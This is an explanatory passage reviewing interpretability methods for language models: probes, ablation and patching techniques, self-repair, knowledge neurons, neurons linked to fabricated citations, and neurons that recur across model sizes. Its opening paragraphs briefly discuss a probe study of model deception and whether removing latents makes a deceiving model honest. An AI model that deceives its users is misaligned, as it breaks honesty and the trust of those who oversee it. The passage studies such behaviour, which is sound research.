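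Similarly accurate probes can also have very different weights. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes with different strengths of regularisation. All had at least 98 per cent accuracy on the training data, but the Jaccard overlap between the 30 most heavily weighted latents of the unregularised probe and those of the most strongly regularised one was only 0.07. The probes were all trained on the same model, so at least some of these lists of latents must be poor guides to what the model uses.

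Across 800 statements, removing 16 latents that were high on both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". The share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The latents affect the model's tendency to answer "True" rather than whether it deceives, so the changed answers do not mean that it became honest. The results come from one layer of one model. When the researchers chose the latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 per cent for latents high on both rankings and 8.5 per cent for those high only on the probe's ranking.

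Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, compared how units inside MLP blocks affect a probe and the model's output. They measured these units before the nonlinearity. Their dataset was the 60 statements in a personality questionnaire, each of which measures one of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. They trained probes to identify the trait from the residual stream of Llama 3 8B, and also asked the model to name it.

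For each trait, they ranked the units by how well their activations separated statements about that trait from statements about the others. They then tried to make the model treat a statement about one trait as a statement about another by raising the units for the target trait to the 99th percentile of their usual activations and lowering the units for the original trait to the 1st.

Changing the top 30 per cent of units in layer 16 switched the probe's prediction to the target trait in more than 80 per cent of trials for some traits. But changing units in that layer alone almost never made the model name the target trait. Changing the top 30 per cent of units across the whole model made it name the target in up to about half of trials. Results varied greatly between traits, and attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" often produced "extraversion" instead.

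The large effect on the probe is expected, because MLP units add their output to the residual stream and the probe takes a weighted sum of that stream. Pushing thousands of units towards values typical of extraversion is likely to shift the probe's prediction towards extraversion, whether or not later layers use the information. An intervention that changes only a probe's prediction therefore shows that the units influence the probe, but gives little evidence about whether they influence the model's behaviour.

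Harada and Hamada suggest that other parts of the model may counteract or dilute the change. Alternatively, the model may name the trait using information that these units do not carry. With only 60 statements and such large groups of units, the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and it reveals little about any single neuron.

### Do sparse probes find features the model uses?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes are less prone to this problem. Such a probe can memorise little, so they consider its success a more reliable sign that the model represents a feature explicitly and uses it later.

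A neuron in a later layer first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, much as a linear probe does. If a weighted sum can recover a feature, later layers could easily read that feature.

Belinkov describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations. This changed the model's predictions little overall but improved them on sentences designed to test whether verbs agree with their subjects. They concluded that probes can identify features a model uses. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that the easier a feature was to extract from a model, the more the model's predictions tended to be consistent with that feature.

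These results conflict less with amnesic probing than they first appear to. Grammatical number matters a lot for choosing between "is" and "are" but not for most other words. An average over all words could therefore make a feature look unimportant even if the model relies on it for the few words where it matters.

Gurnee and colleagues used single-neuron probes to find neurons for particular languages and kinds of text, then set them to zero, a direct test of whether the model uses them. In the smallest Pythia model, removing one French neuron increased the prediction error on French text by an average of 8 per cent and had little effect on other languages. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2 per cent. The researchers had chosen these neurons for close study, so the results do not show how often a probe selects a neuron that the model uses.

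In a broader comparison, Antverg and Belinkov found that for all three rankings, changing the highest-ranked neurons affected the output much more than changing random ones, and changing the lowest-ranked neurons had no effect. Neurons that predict an attribute well are therefore better candidates than random neurons.

But this does not prove that a model uses the particular neuron a sparse probe selects. In the two-neuron model, the probe on a₂ is as sparse as possible, cannot memorise anything and would have high selectivity on a control task, but the neuron it reads has no effect. Limiting a probe's capacity stops it from computing a feature that the model doesn't represent, but doesn't ensure that later layers read the feature from the same place as the probe.

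Sparsity can even make the choice of neuron more arbitrary. Suppose ten neurons carry identical copies of a feature and the output depends on only one of them. A one-neuron probe would select that neuron only a tenth of the time, whereas a probe that used all ten would at least include it. A sparse probe is also more likely to miss neurons that matter only in combination, like the exclusive-or pair.

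Researchers could measure how reliably a good probing score indicates causal use by matching each neuron that sparse probes select, across many features, with an unselected neuron that is about equally active. They would then intervene on both and compare how often the selected and unselected neurons change the output in the way expected for the feature. If 60 per cent of the selected neurons did so, compared with 5 per cent of the others, sparse probes would be very useful for finding candidates, although 40 per cent of the neurons they selected would not have the expected effect.

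## Testing use by changing activations

Researchers who change a neuron's activation often measure the effect on the output by the margin:

margin = score of the correct answer − score of a chosen alternative

The model gives each possible next token a score. Suppose "Paris" scores 4 points more than "Stockholm". An intervention that lowers this margin to 1 point removes 75 per cent of it, but the model still answers "Paris". The answer changes to "Stockholm" only if the margin falls by more than 100 per cent, to below zero.

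### Five ways to change an activation

The result also depends on the new value.

| Intervention | New activation | What a change in the output indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The output depends on the neuron's usual level, on how it varies, or both |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a dataset | The output depends on how far this input's activation is from the average |
| Resampling ablation | Its value on another input | The output depends on the neuron having a value that suits this input |
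| Patching | Its value on a chosen source input | The output depends on a difference between the two inputs that the neuron carries |
| Shifting | Its old value, moved towards the average for another class | Moving the neuron this way can push the output towards that class |

Mean ablation can create unnatural activations. A neuron that is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 5, which later layers never normally receive from it. Resampling uses only values the neuron takes on actual inputs. When a researcher resamples several neurons, taking all the values from the same input is safer, because mixing inputs can produce combinations that never occur.

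Patching allows the most specific prediction. If a neuron represents French, copying its activation from a French sentence into an English one should make French words more likely. A drop in the probability of English words would be weaker evidence, because almost any damage to the model could cause it.

### When zeroing misleads

Zeroing a neuron can ruin an answer even if the neuron carries no information about the question. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when s is positive and "Stockholm" when s is negative, where

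s = c + g − 2

Neuron c is 1 when Paris is correct and −1 when Stockholm is correct. Neuron g is 2.5 on every question. The model always answers correctly, because s is either 1.5 or −0.5.

Setting g to zero changes these values to −1 and −3, so the model answers "Stockholm" every time and gets every Paris question wrong. But g has the same value on every question, so it carries no information about which city is correct. Replacing it with its mean, or with its value on another question, changes nothing. The model's answers depend on g as a fixed term, like the constant −2.

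Zeroing can also miss neurons that the model does use. Suppose two neurons both copy a feature z, and the output is

y = min(1, a₁ + a₂)

On an input that has the feature, both neurons are 1 and so is y. Zeroing either one alone leaves y at 1, and zeroing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

On an input without the feature, setting either neuron to 1 raises y from 0 to 1, which shows that the model uses both. Each neuron is therefore sufficient to raise y, although neither is necessary. An unused neuron, like the second one in the earlier two-neuron model, would have no effect in either test.

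### Zeroing and shifting the same neurons

The earlier experiment by Antverg and Belinkov on Spanish gender, in layer 2 of M-BERT, shows how much shifting and zeroing can differ. They changed the 50 neurons with the largest differences between class means:

| Intervention on the 50 neurons | Wrong predictions | Right word, wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting towards the other gender | 49% | 37% |
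| Zeroing | 1% | 0% |

Both columns are shares of all predictions.

The same pattern appeared in most of their experiments. Zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not affect the output. When they zeroed 600 to 700, the model made many errors, but most were meaningless punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the neurons at the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing those at the top.

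The difference arises partly because shifting can move a neuron's activation much further than zeroing. If a neuron averages 0.5 on masculine words and −0.5 on feminine words, zeroing it on a masculine word with the average activation moves it by 0.5, to halfway between the classes. Shifting it with the multiplier of 8 that Antverg and Belinkov used for their highest-ranked neuron would move it from 0.5 to −7.5, 16 times as far and well beyond any ordinary feminine value.

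Zeroing 50 neurons also leaves 718 others that may carry gender, so the model may still produce the right form. Shifting the 50 strongly in the opposite direction can outweigh the information in the others. The 1 per cent error rate therefore does not rule out that the model uses these neurons, and the 37 per cent does not show that it uses them at their normal activations. Antverg and Belinkov tried maximum multipliers from 1 to 12. Low ones rarely produced the intended change, while high ones caused more errors of other kinds.

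### How much of a group matters?

In Cammarata's essay on interpretable neurons, Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. Goodfire then removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, which it had found by tracing which units influenced the answer, and the model answered "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after this removal, but 0.91 when Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

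This is good evidence that the group affects the answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asks how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary and whether other neurons could do the same job. The public account of the Goodfire experiment does not explain the choice of 18 neurons, describe the type of removal, or report results for smaller sets.

Yavuz tested groups of 12 neurons in much smaller models, rather than Goodfire's neurons, and changed the activations of each group at the last token of the prompt. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, which is few enough to test them all.

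The first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal lowered the margin. The group did well on several common checks:

- zeroing it lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect;
- the effect of a subset was close to the sum of the effects of its neurons;
- the subsets had nearly the same relative effects when Yavuz reworded the questions;
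- zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions.

Yet replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, even when the other question had a different correct option. Their activations were typically about 2.5 in size and usually differed by only about 0.12 from their average on other questions. Much as with g in the Paris example, the model depended on the neurons' steady level, but there was no evidence that they carried anything specific to a question.

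Yavuz's selection method made this result more likely, because ranking neurons by the effect of zeroing them favours neurons with a high activation on every question. But many researchers select and test neurons in the same way, so the warning applies to their work too.

The second study used questions that require two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to connect the film to Simba, then Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept those that a model answered correctly by a clear margin, provided it also got both facts right separately.

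For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the question about the first fact, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" A flip means the model came to prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba", over the correct one.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
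| Generated text began with the intermediate answer | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Median size of the smallest subset that flipped an answer | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped answers with two sufficient subsets that shared no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median drop in margin on the original question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
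| Median drop in margin on other two-fact questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

Changing the activations of a few neurons was usually enough to flip an answer. Flipping the answer to the *Lion King* question took at least 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer, so a group that changes an answer may be only one of several that can.

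Whether a group seems unique also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose two neurons can each lower the margin by 2.5 points. If the margin is 2, changing either neuron flips the answer. If it is 4, flipping the answer takes both changes, so each neuron looks indispensable. Yavuz found separate sufficient subsets in 13 of the 15 flipped cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the Qwen results, so this pattern needs testing on new questions.

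The groups clearly contained something specific to their questions, because they had little effect on other questions. But this doesn't establish that they represented Simba. Patching in values from an unrelated two-fact question lowered the margin by a median of 85 to 92 per cent, about half as much as the matching first-fact question did, so some of the effect came from disrupting the original answer. The models may also fall back on "Simba" when that answer is disrupted. Even without any intervention, they answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 questions correctly, and they typically gave the intermediate answer when they were wrong.

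At the last token of the source prompt, the model is about to output "Simba", so the patched neurons might simply promote that word rather than take part in the reasoning that normally leads from the film to Scar. A stronger test would patch from a prompt that makes Simba relevant but has a different answer.

Yavuz's study is a single-author preprint that used at most 11 questions per model. Its models have 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion in Goodfire's experiment. Each question had only one random control group, and Yavuz did not generate text to confirm that the separate subsets worked. The results show that small, interchangeable groups can exist, but not how common they are in larger models.

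### Keeping a group and removing the rest

Removing a group tests whether a model needs it. Arora and colleagues also tested whether a group is enough, by keeping its neurons active and setting all other MLP neurons to their means. In their experiments on verb agreement, the margin compares the right form of a verb with the wrong one, such as "are" with "is". They calculate:

faithfulness = (margin with only the group intact − margin with everything ablated) / (normal margin − margin with everything ablated)

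A second score, completeness, has the same formula but uses the margin after ablating only the group. An ideal group has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, suppose the margin is normally 4 and drops to 0 when every neuron is set to its mean. If the margin is 3.6 with only the group intact and 0.2 with only the group ablated, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

The circuits of about 200 neurons described earlier came close to both ideals on new sentences. Mean ablation gives no credit to a neuron with a constant activation, which avoids the fault in Yavuz's first study. The completeness score also makes a spare set of neurons elsewhere unlikely, because the model almost stopped preferring the right verb with only the circuits ablated. The circuits could still contain interchangeable neurons. The test sentences followed four fixed patterns, so the circuits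 may not cover agreement in ordinary text.

Arora and colleagues then studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method identified 257 influential neurons, and they hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six clusters, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each cluster's activations by a factor between −4 and 4.

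Changing a cluster's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six clusters, all except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name capitals of other states, which fits the label well. These results are suggestive, but the researchers selected the neurons by hand and chose a separate factor for each cluster. With this much freedom, changing random neurons might also alter some answers, and the main text has no such comparison.

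Their test of a single neuron from the "say a capital" cluster is more convincing. They varied its strength between zero and twice its normal activation on 50 similar questions. In most cases, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". They used many questions and moderate strengths, so an accidental result is less likely. But "Texas" is also an intermediate answer, so the experiment cannot fully establish whether the neuron is for naming capitals or whether losing it disrupts the second step in some other way.

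### Neurons for false citations

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that make Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct invent parts of academic references. They trained a sparse classifier for each of five fields: title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). To reduce dependence on a particular sample, they repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons selected in more than 60 per cent of the runs. This left 30 to 224 neurons per field, with the fewest for DOI and the most for title.

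They then multiplied the neurons' activations by different factors and asked the model for new references. The table shows the accuracy of the field each group was meant to affect.

| Field | Normal | Zeroed | Halved | Doubled | Multiplied by 4 | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 76.5% | 73.2% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 24.2% | 13.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
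| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 44.3% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 41.1% | 38.9% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 57.3% | 47.4% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Amplifying each field's neurons lowered accuracy in that field. Chen and colleagues call this their clearest evidence that the neurons promote hallucination, but their random control only zeroed neurons. Multiplying random neurons by four might also lower accuracy. Some of the damage clearly extended beyond the target field, because amplifying the title neurons also reduced the accuracy of author names to zero and of DOIs to 2.4 per cent. The DOI neurons were more selective, since amplifying them lowered DOI accuracy but raised accuracy in the other four fields.

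The benefits of suppression are less certain. Zeroing improved titles and authors by about 6 percentage points each, barely changed DOIs, and made years and venues worse. Each condition had about 100 references, so differences of 6 points could easily be due to chance.

The comparison with random neurons makes zeroing the selected neurons look more effective than it is, because removing random neurons lowered accuracy in all five fields. Zeroing the selected neurons gave higher accuracy than random removal in four fields, but noticeably higher accuracy than the unmodified model in only two. The test against random removal gave p = 0.062, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

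The study gives reasonable evidence that these neurons affect citations and weaker evidence that they cause false ones. The case would be much stronger if the study also tested random groups of neurons from the same layers, with similar activity, at every intervention strength.

### Self-repair

After an ablation, later parts of a model sometimes change in ways that partly restore the output, an effect called self-repair. Self-repair can make the ablated component look less important than its direct contribution would suggest. Researchers have found attention heads that seemed to take over when others were missing, and neurons that stopped counteracting a head once it was removed.

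In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this apparent response exists before the ablation. Suppose a neuron with activation u adds 3u to the margin, and a later neuron takes u as input and adds −u. When u is 1, the margin is 3 − 1 = 2. When u is 0, both contributions and the margin are 0.

Removing u eliminates a direct contribution of 3, but the margin drops by only 2 because the later neuron's contribution rises from −1 to 0. The later neuron follows the same rule throughout, and its contribution changes because it has lost the signal it was opposing, not because it is compensating for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight.

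To test this idea, they vary an activation gradually instead of only removing it. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs in a single detail. If a neuron's activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, then setting it to v gives a dose of

dose = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it midway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

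On this scale, the effect of zeroing can differ greatly between neurons. Zeroing is a dose of 0 for a neuron with activations of 0.5 and −0.5 on two inputs, but a dose of −25 for one with activations of 2.6 and 2.4. The shift from 0.5 to −7.5 in the Spanish gender example is a dose of −15. Both this shift and the dose of −25 go far beyond the difference between the two inputs.

In four models from different developers, Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two neurons that together accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the correct verdict, "True" or "False". They varied these core neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later units. For 68 of the units, the contribution changed in a roughly straight line:

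contribution = baseline + γ × dose

Of these, 52 were counterweights, with a negative γ, and 16 reinforced the core neurons. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. This supports the view that the units respond gradually, rather than acting as a backup that turns on only after a failure.

The evidence explains some self-repair well but doesn't support a single explanation for all of it. The main experiments cover one true-or-false task, and the researchers looked for later units that promote or suppress words related to truth. The straight-line rule holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and zeroing can amount to a dose far outside that range. Three of the ten attention heads they could test in GPT-2 Small did not follow the rule. A model could also contain genuine substitutes, like the two interchangeable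 neurons.

An ablation result is still correct when there are counterweights, but it measures the effect on the whole model. In the small example, removing u lowers the margin by 2, but this should not be read as the size of u's direct contribution.

### Knowledge neurons and editing

The results of an intervention can be hard to interpret, as the dispute over "knowledge neurons" shows. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues looked for neurons that store facts in BERT. They gave the model fill-in-the-blank sentences, estimated each neuron's influence on the model's prediction of the correct word, and kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact.

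Dai and colleagues found about four neurons per fact. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by about 31 per cent. They concluded that these neurons express factual knowledge.

Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same approach to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these". They found neurons for grammatical patterns too, although these patterns are not facts. Changing the neurons altered probabilities, but usually not enough to change which word the model preferred. Niu and colleagues argue that MLP weights store complex patterns that help produce particular tokens, and that calling these patterns knowledge is an oversimplification.

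Their objection is persuasive because different wordings of a fact usually have the same answer. A neuron that promotes the word "Dublin" would respond to many questions about the capital of Ireland without representing the fact that Dublin is the capital. A researcher could test for this by asking the model which country has Dublin as its capital. The neuron should affect the answer "Ireland" if it represents the fact, but need not if it only promotes the word "Dublin".

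Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied a related assumption, that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. They used causal tracing, which disrupts the name of a subject and then restores activations at one layer to see how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They also edited facts by changing the weights at different layers. The tracing results were almost useless for predicting which layer would be best to edit.

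In the earlier two-neuron model, changing the unused neuron's weight from 0 to −1 makes the output 0 on every input, even though that neuron had no effect before the edit. A successful edit therefore shows that changing those weights can control the answer, not that the model stored or read the fact there.

### An order of checks

Before intervening, a researcher should state which output they expect to change and in which direction. The checks below start with the simplest alternative explanation.

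1. **Matched random neurons.** Intervene on many random groups with the same size, layers and typical activity. If they have a similar effect, the result supports no special claim about the selected neurons. If the selected group has a clearly larger effect, the output depends on it in some way. If nothing changes, switch the neurons on where the feature is absent before concluding that the model does not use them.

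2. **Values from other inputs.** Replace the activations with values from inputs that have the feature and from inputs that lack it. If neither changes the output but zeroing does, the model needs a steady level, and there is no evidence that it uses information about the feature. If only values from inputs without the feature change the output, and in the predicted way, the model probably uses that information. If both kinds of value do equal damage, the neurons carry something specific to the input, but it may not be the feature.

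3. **Several strengths.** Move the activations gradually through their natural range, then beyond it. A steady change within the range supports a role in the model's normal behaviour. An effect that appears only at extreme values shows that the neurons can steer the output, but not that the model normally uses them this way.

4. **Subsets.** Test smaller groups, exhaustively if possible. If four of 12 neurons produce the full effect, the other eight are unnecessary for it. If two separate subsets each work, the researcher has found one sufficient group among several. Neurons are necessary only if the effect disappears without them while the rest of the model still works normally.

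5. **Rephrasings and new examples.** An effect on one wording supports a claim about that prompt. If it survives rephrasing, the claim can cover the question. Only success on many different examples supports a claim about the feature in general.

6. **Side effects.** Measure unrelated answers and ordinary text prediction as well. If they stay the same, the effect is selective. If they get worse, the neurons may have several roles, or the intervention may have caused general damage, so a label such as "French neuron" would be too narrow.

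By these checks, Yavuz's *Lion King* result in Qwen3-1.7B supports the fairly narrow claim that replacing the activations of as few as four neurons at the last token of this question can make the model rank "Simba" above "Scar". Calling them "the Simba neurons" would require evidence that they respond to Simba in other questions and that their effect does not come from disrupting "Scar".

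## How neurons change as models grow

Suppose a probe finds a French neuron in a small model. A larger model trained on the same text might have a cleaner French neuron, several neurons for different kinds of French text, or no single neuron that stands out. Researchers have studied this by probing models of different sizes for the same features, and by matching neurons between models without labels.

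### The same features at seven sizes

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained probes on all seven Pythia models, using adaptive thresholding to reduce the number of neurons from 256 to one. For each model, they took the held-out F1 of the best layer and averaged it over the features in a collection. A feature is more sparsely represented if a probe needs fewer neurons to reach a given F1. For example, if a probe for Python code needs 16 neurons to reach 0.9 in a small model but only one in a large model, the large model represents Python more sparsely.

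Sparsity increased with size on average, but not for every kind of feature:

| Features | Neurons needed in larger models | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Programming languages, facts about people | Fewer | Only larger models learn some features well enough |
| Parts of speech, compound words | About the same | Even small models have learned them |
| Some of the simplest properties of plain text | More | Several specific neurons replace one general neuron |

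Individual features differed in ways the averages don't show. The researchers looked at the best single neuron for each feature and found that some features gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, while others lost one. Many changed little or varied without an obvious pattern.

### Learning rarer features

The explanation in the first two rows comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023). They propose that a model's abilities consist of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. If the k-th quantum helps on a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), then a model that has learned the first n quanta has

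loss − lowest possible loss ∝ n^−α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with 100 times more parameters learns about 100 times more quanta. The researchers measured a scaling exponent of about 0.083 for the first six Pythia models. With this exponent, 100 times more quanta would remove only about a third of the remaining loss (100^−0.083 ≈ 0.68), because the additional quanta are rarely useful.

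Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on small networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The task had 500 subtasks, some much more common than others, each requiring the network to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Larger networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of how common they were. The loss on each subtask fell abruptly at some network size, but the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly.

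Real language models fit this picture less well. The researchers measured the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens, and most tokens became easier to predict at several model sizes rather than at one. They suggest that predicting these tokens depends on many quanta. This could be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since many small jumps together look the same as gradual improvement. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. That error matters less here, because all the Pythia models trained for the same number of steps.

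The quantization model does not by itself explain why a larger model would concentrate information in one neuron. A quantum is a skill, and Michaud and colleagues do not claim that each one occupies a single neuron. If a small model has not learned that someone is a politician, a probe should fail however many neurons it uses. If a probe succeeds with 256 neurons but fails with one, the model contains the information but spreads it across neurons. Gurnee and colleagues go beyond the quantization model when they suggest that some features get their own neuron only in sufficiently large models.

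### Neuron splitting

Gurnee and colleagues use neuron splitting, an idea from Elhage and colleagues (2022), to explain why some features need more neurons in larger models. In their example, a small model might have one neuron for all text in capital letters, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet.

The larger model's three neurons would form a union, like the sport neurons described earlier, so a probe for capital letters would need all three to match the small model's single neuron. The probe would therefore find a less sparse representation in the larger model, even though that model distinguishes more kinds of capital letters.

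Gurnee and colleagues inferred splitting from these scores rather than observing it directly. As a more direct test, they suggest that future work train a probe to predict the activation of one general neuron from the sum of a few more specific neurons. The case for splitting would be much stronger if a small model's capitals neuron closely matched the sum of three neurons in a larger model, and those three rarely fired together. Even then, "splitting" would be a metaphor, because the two models were trained separately and no neuron in the small one literally divided into several in the large one.

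Together, the two explanations could also fit any trend in sparsity. Learning rarer features accounts for an increase, splitting accounts for a decrease, and a balance between them could account for no change. To test them, a researcher would need to predict the direction for each feature in advance, for instance from how common the feature is and how many distinct uses it has.

The probing scores leave several other explanations open:

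- **More neurons to choose from.** The largest model has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, and 32 layers rather than six. The best score among more candidates tends to be higher, even if the typical neuron is no better. The researchers compared their probes with probes on random mixtures of neurons, but this does not correct for choosing the best layer from a longer list.
- **The shape of the model.** Pythia 410M has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, while Pythia 1B has 16 layers of 8,192. A difference between them could come from depth or width rather than total size.
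- **Chance differences between training runs.** The study used one model of each size. Some of the irregular changes might disappear, or reverse, with different starting weights.
- **Correlated features.** A larger model may have a better neuron for something that accompanies the label, such as a sport instead of its athletes. The probe's score would rise without the model representing the labelled feature any more sparsely.

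### Removing one neuron

Gurnee and colleagues found that removing one French neuron increased the loss on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest Pythia model but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest.

The effect is 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons. This is roughly what we would expect if each neuron contributed equally, but two hand-picked neurons cannot establish a trend. The two neurons may not represent the same feature, either. The researchers' examples of language neurons come from the smallest model, while their examples from the largest model respond to sources of text, such as US patent documents.

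If the difference is real, other neurons in the larger model may carry the same information, so removing one has little effect. The removed neuron may also cover only part of the feature, as splitting would predict, or later layers may get the information from elsewhere. Setting a neuron to zero can be a larger change for one neuron than for another, so the intervention itself could cause part of the difference.

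Another experiment, on facts about people, has the same ambiguity. Gurnee and colleagues removed individual neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. This had very little effect on how well the model classified people by these properties. The researchers suggest that an earlier part of the model may already have computed the fact, with these neurons only responding to it, or that other neurons made up for the loss.

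### Neurons that recur across training runs

A probe can only reveal changes in features that someone has labelled. Researchers can compare models without labels by running them on the same text and looking for pairs of neurons with similar activations. A neuron that appears in independently trained models is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared the neurons of five models that had the same GPT-2 architecture and training data but different random starting weights. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other four.

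With so many candidates, every neuron will have a best match of some kind. The researchers therefore also looked for the best match after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, which destroys any special role for single neurons. They averaged the difference over the other models:

excess correlation = average of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

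For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.75 with real neurons and 0.20 with random mixtures has an excess correlation of 0.55. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess correlation exceeded 0.5, though they acknowledge that no principled cut-off exists.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium, or about 1.3 per cent, counted as universal. Most of these had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a particular letter, others to the token after a comma or to medical text. Universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as we would expect of neurons that respond to one specific feature.

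The effect of size was unclear. In GPT2-small, 4.16 per cent of neurons were universal, a larger share than in GPT2-medium. That is about 1,530 of its 36,864 neurons, so GPT2-small also had more universal neurons in total. Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT2-small, but only 1.26 per cent of them, or about 460, were universal. Since two models of the same size can differ by a factor of three, a comparison between two sizes is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

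*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models during training. Universal neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80 per cent of them were still universal at the next stages of training. Removing them significantly increased the loss, and removing those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect. These neurons matter to the output as a group, but similar activations do not show that a particular pair of neurons serves the same purpose in two models.

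### Recurring neurons in larger models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) measured recurring neurons over a much wider range of model sizes. They compared language models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Each comparison used models of about the same size from different families.

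The models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first divided the text at the token boundaries both models shared and averaged each neuron's activations within each piece. They then calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons over about 10 million tokens. Two neurons counted as a match only if each had its highest correlation with the other. The researchers call the matched units Rosetta neurons.

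The number of matches closely followed a power law:

number of recurring neurons = c × (total number of neurons)^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 in every comparison. An exponent below 1 means that larger models have more recurring neurons, but that these make up a smaller share of the total. From the smallest to the largest models, the number of neurons grows about 50-fold:

| Exponent | Growth in recurring neurons | Their share compared with the smallest model |
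|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 times | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15 times | 31% |

For example, suppose 4,000 of a small model's 40,000 neurons recur, and the number that recur grows as the total number of neurons to the power 0.6. In a large model with 2 million neurons, about 42,000 would recur. Their share would fall from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, while the number of other neurons would rise from 36,000 to nearly 2 million.

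Two controls make it unlikely that the matching procedure produced this pattern. In untrained models with random weights, the researchers found few matches and no consistent growth with size. They also shuffled the text positions in one of two trained models, which keeps each neuron's range of activations but breaks the link with the other model. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, again with no systematic growth.

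Larger models may contain more near-copies of the same neuron. Each neuron can be matched with only one partner, so most of these copies would not count, and the share of recurring neurons would fall even if all the copies had the same function. Dravid and colleagues tried a looser rule that accepts a pair if each neuron is among the other's several best matches. This produced more pairs, but the exponents stayed well below 1, so near-copies are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

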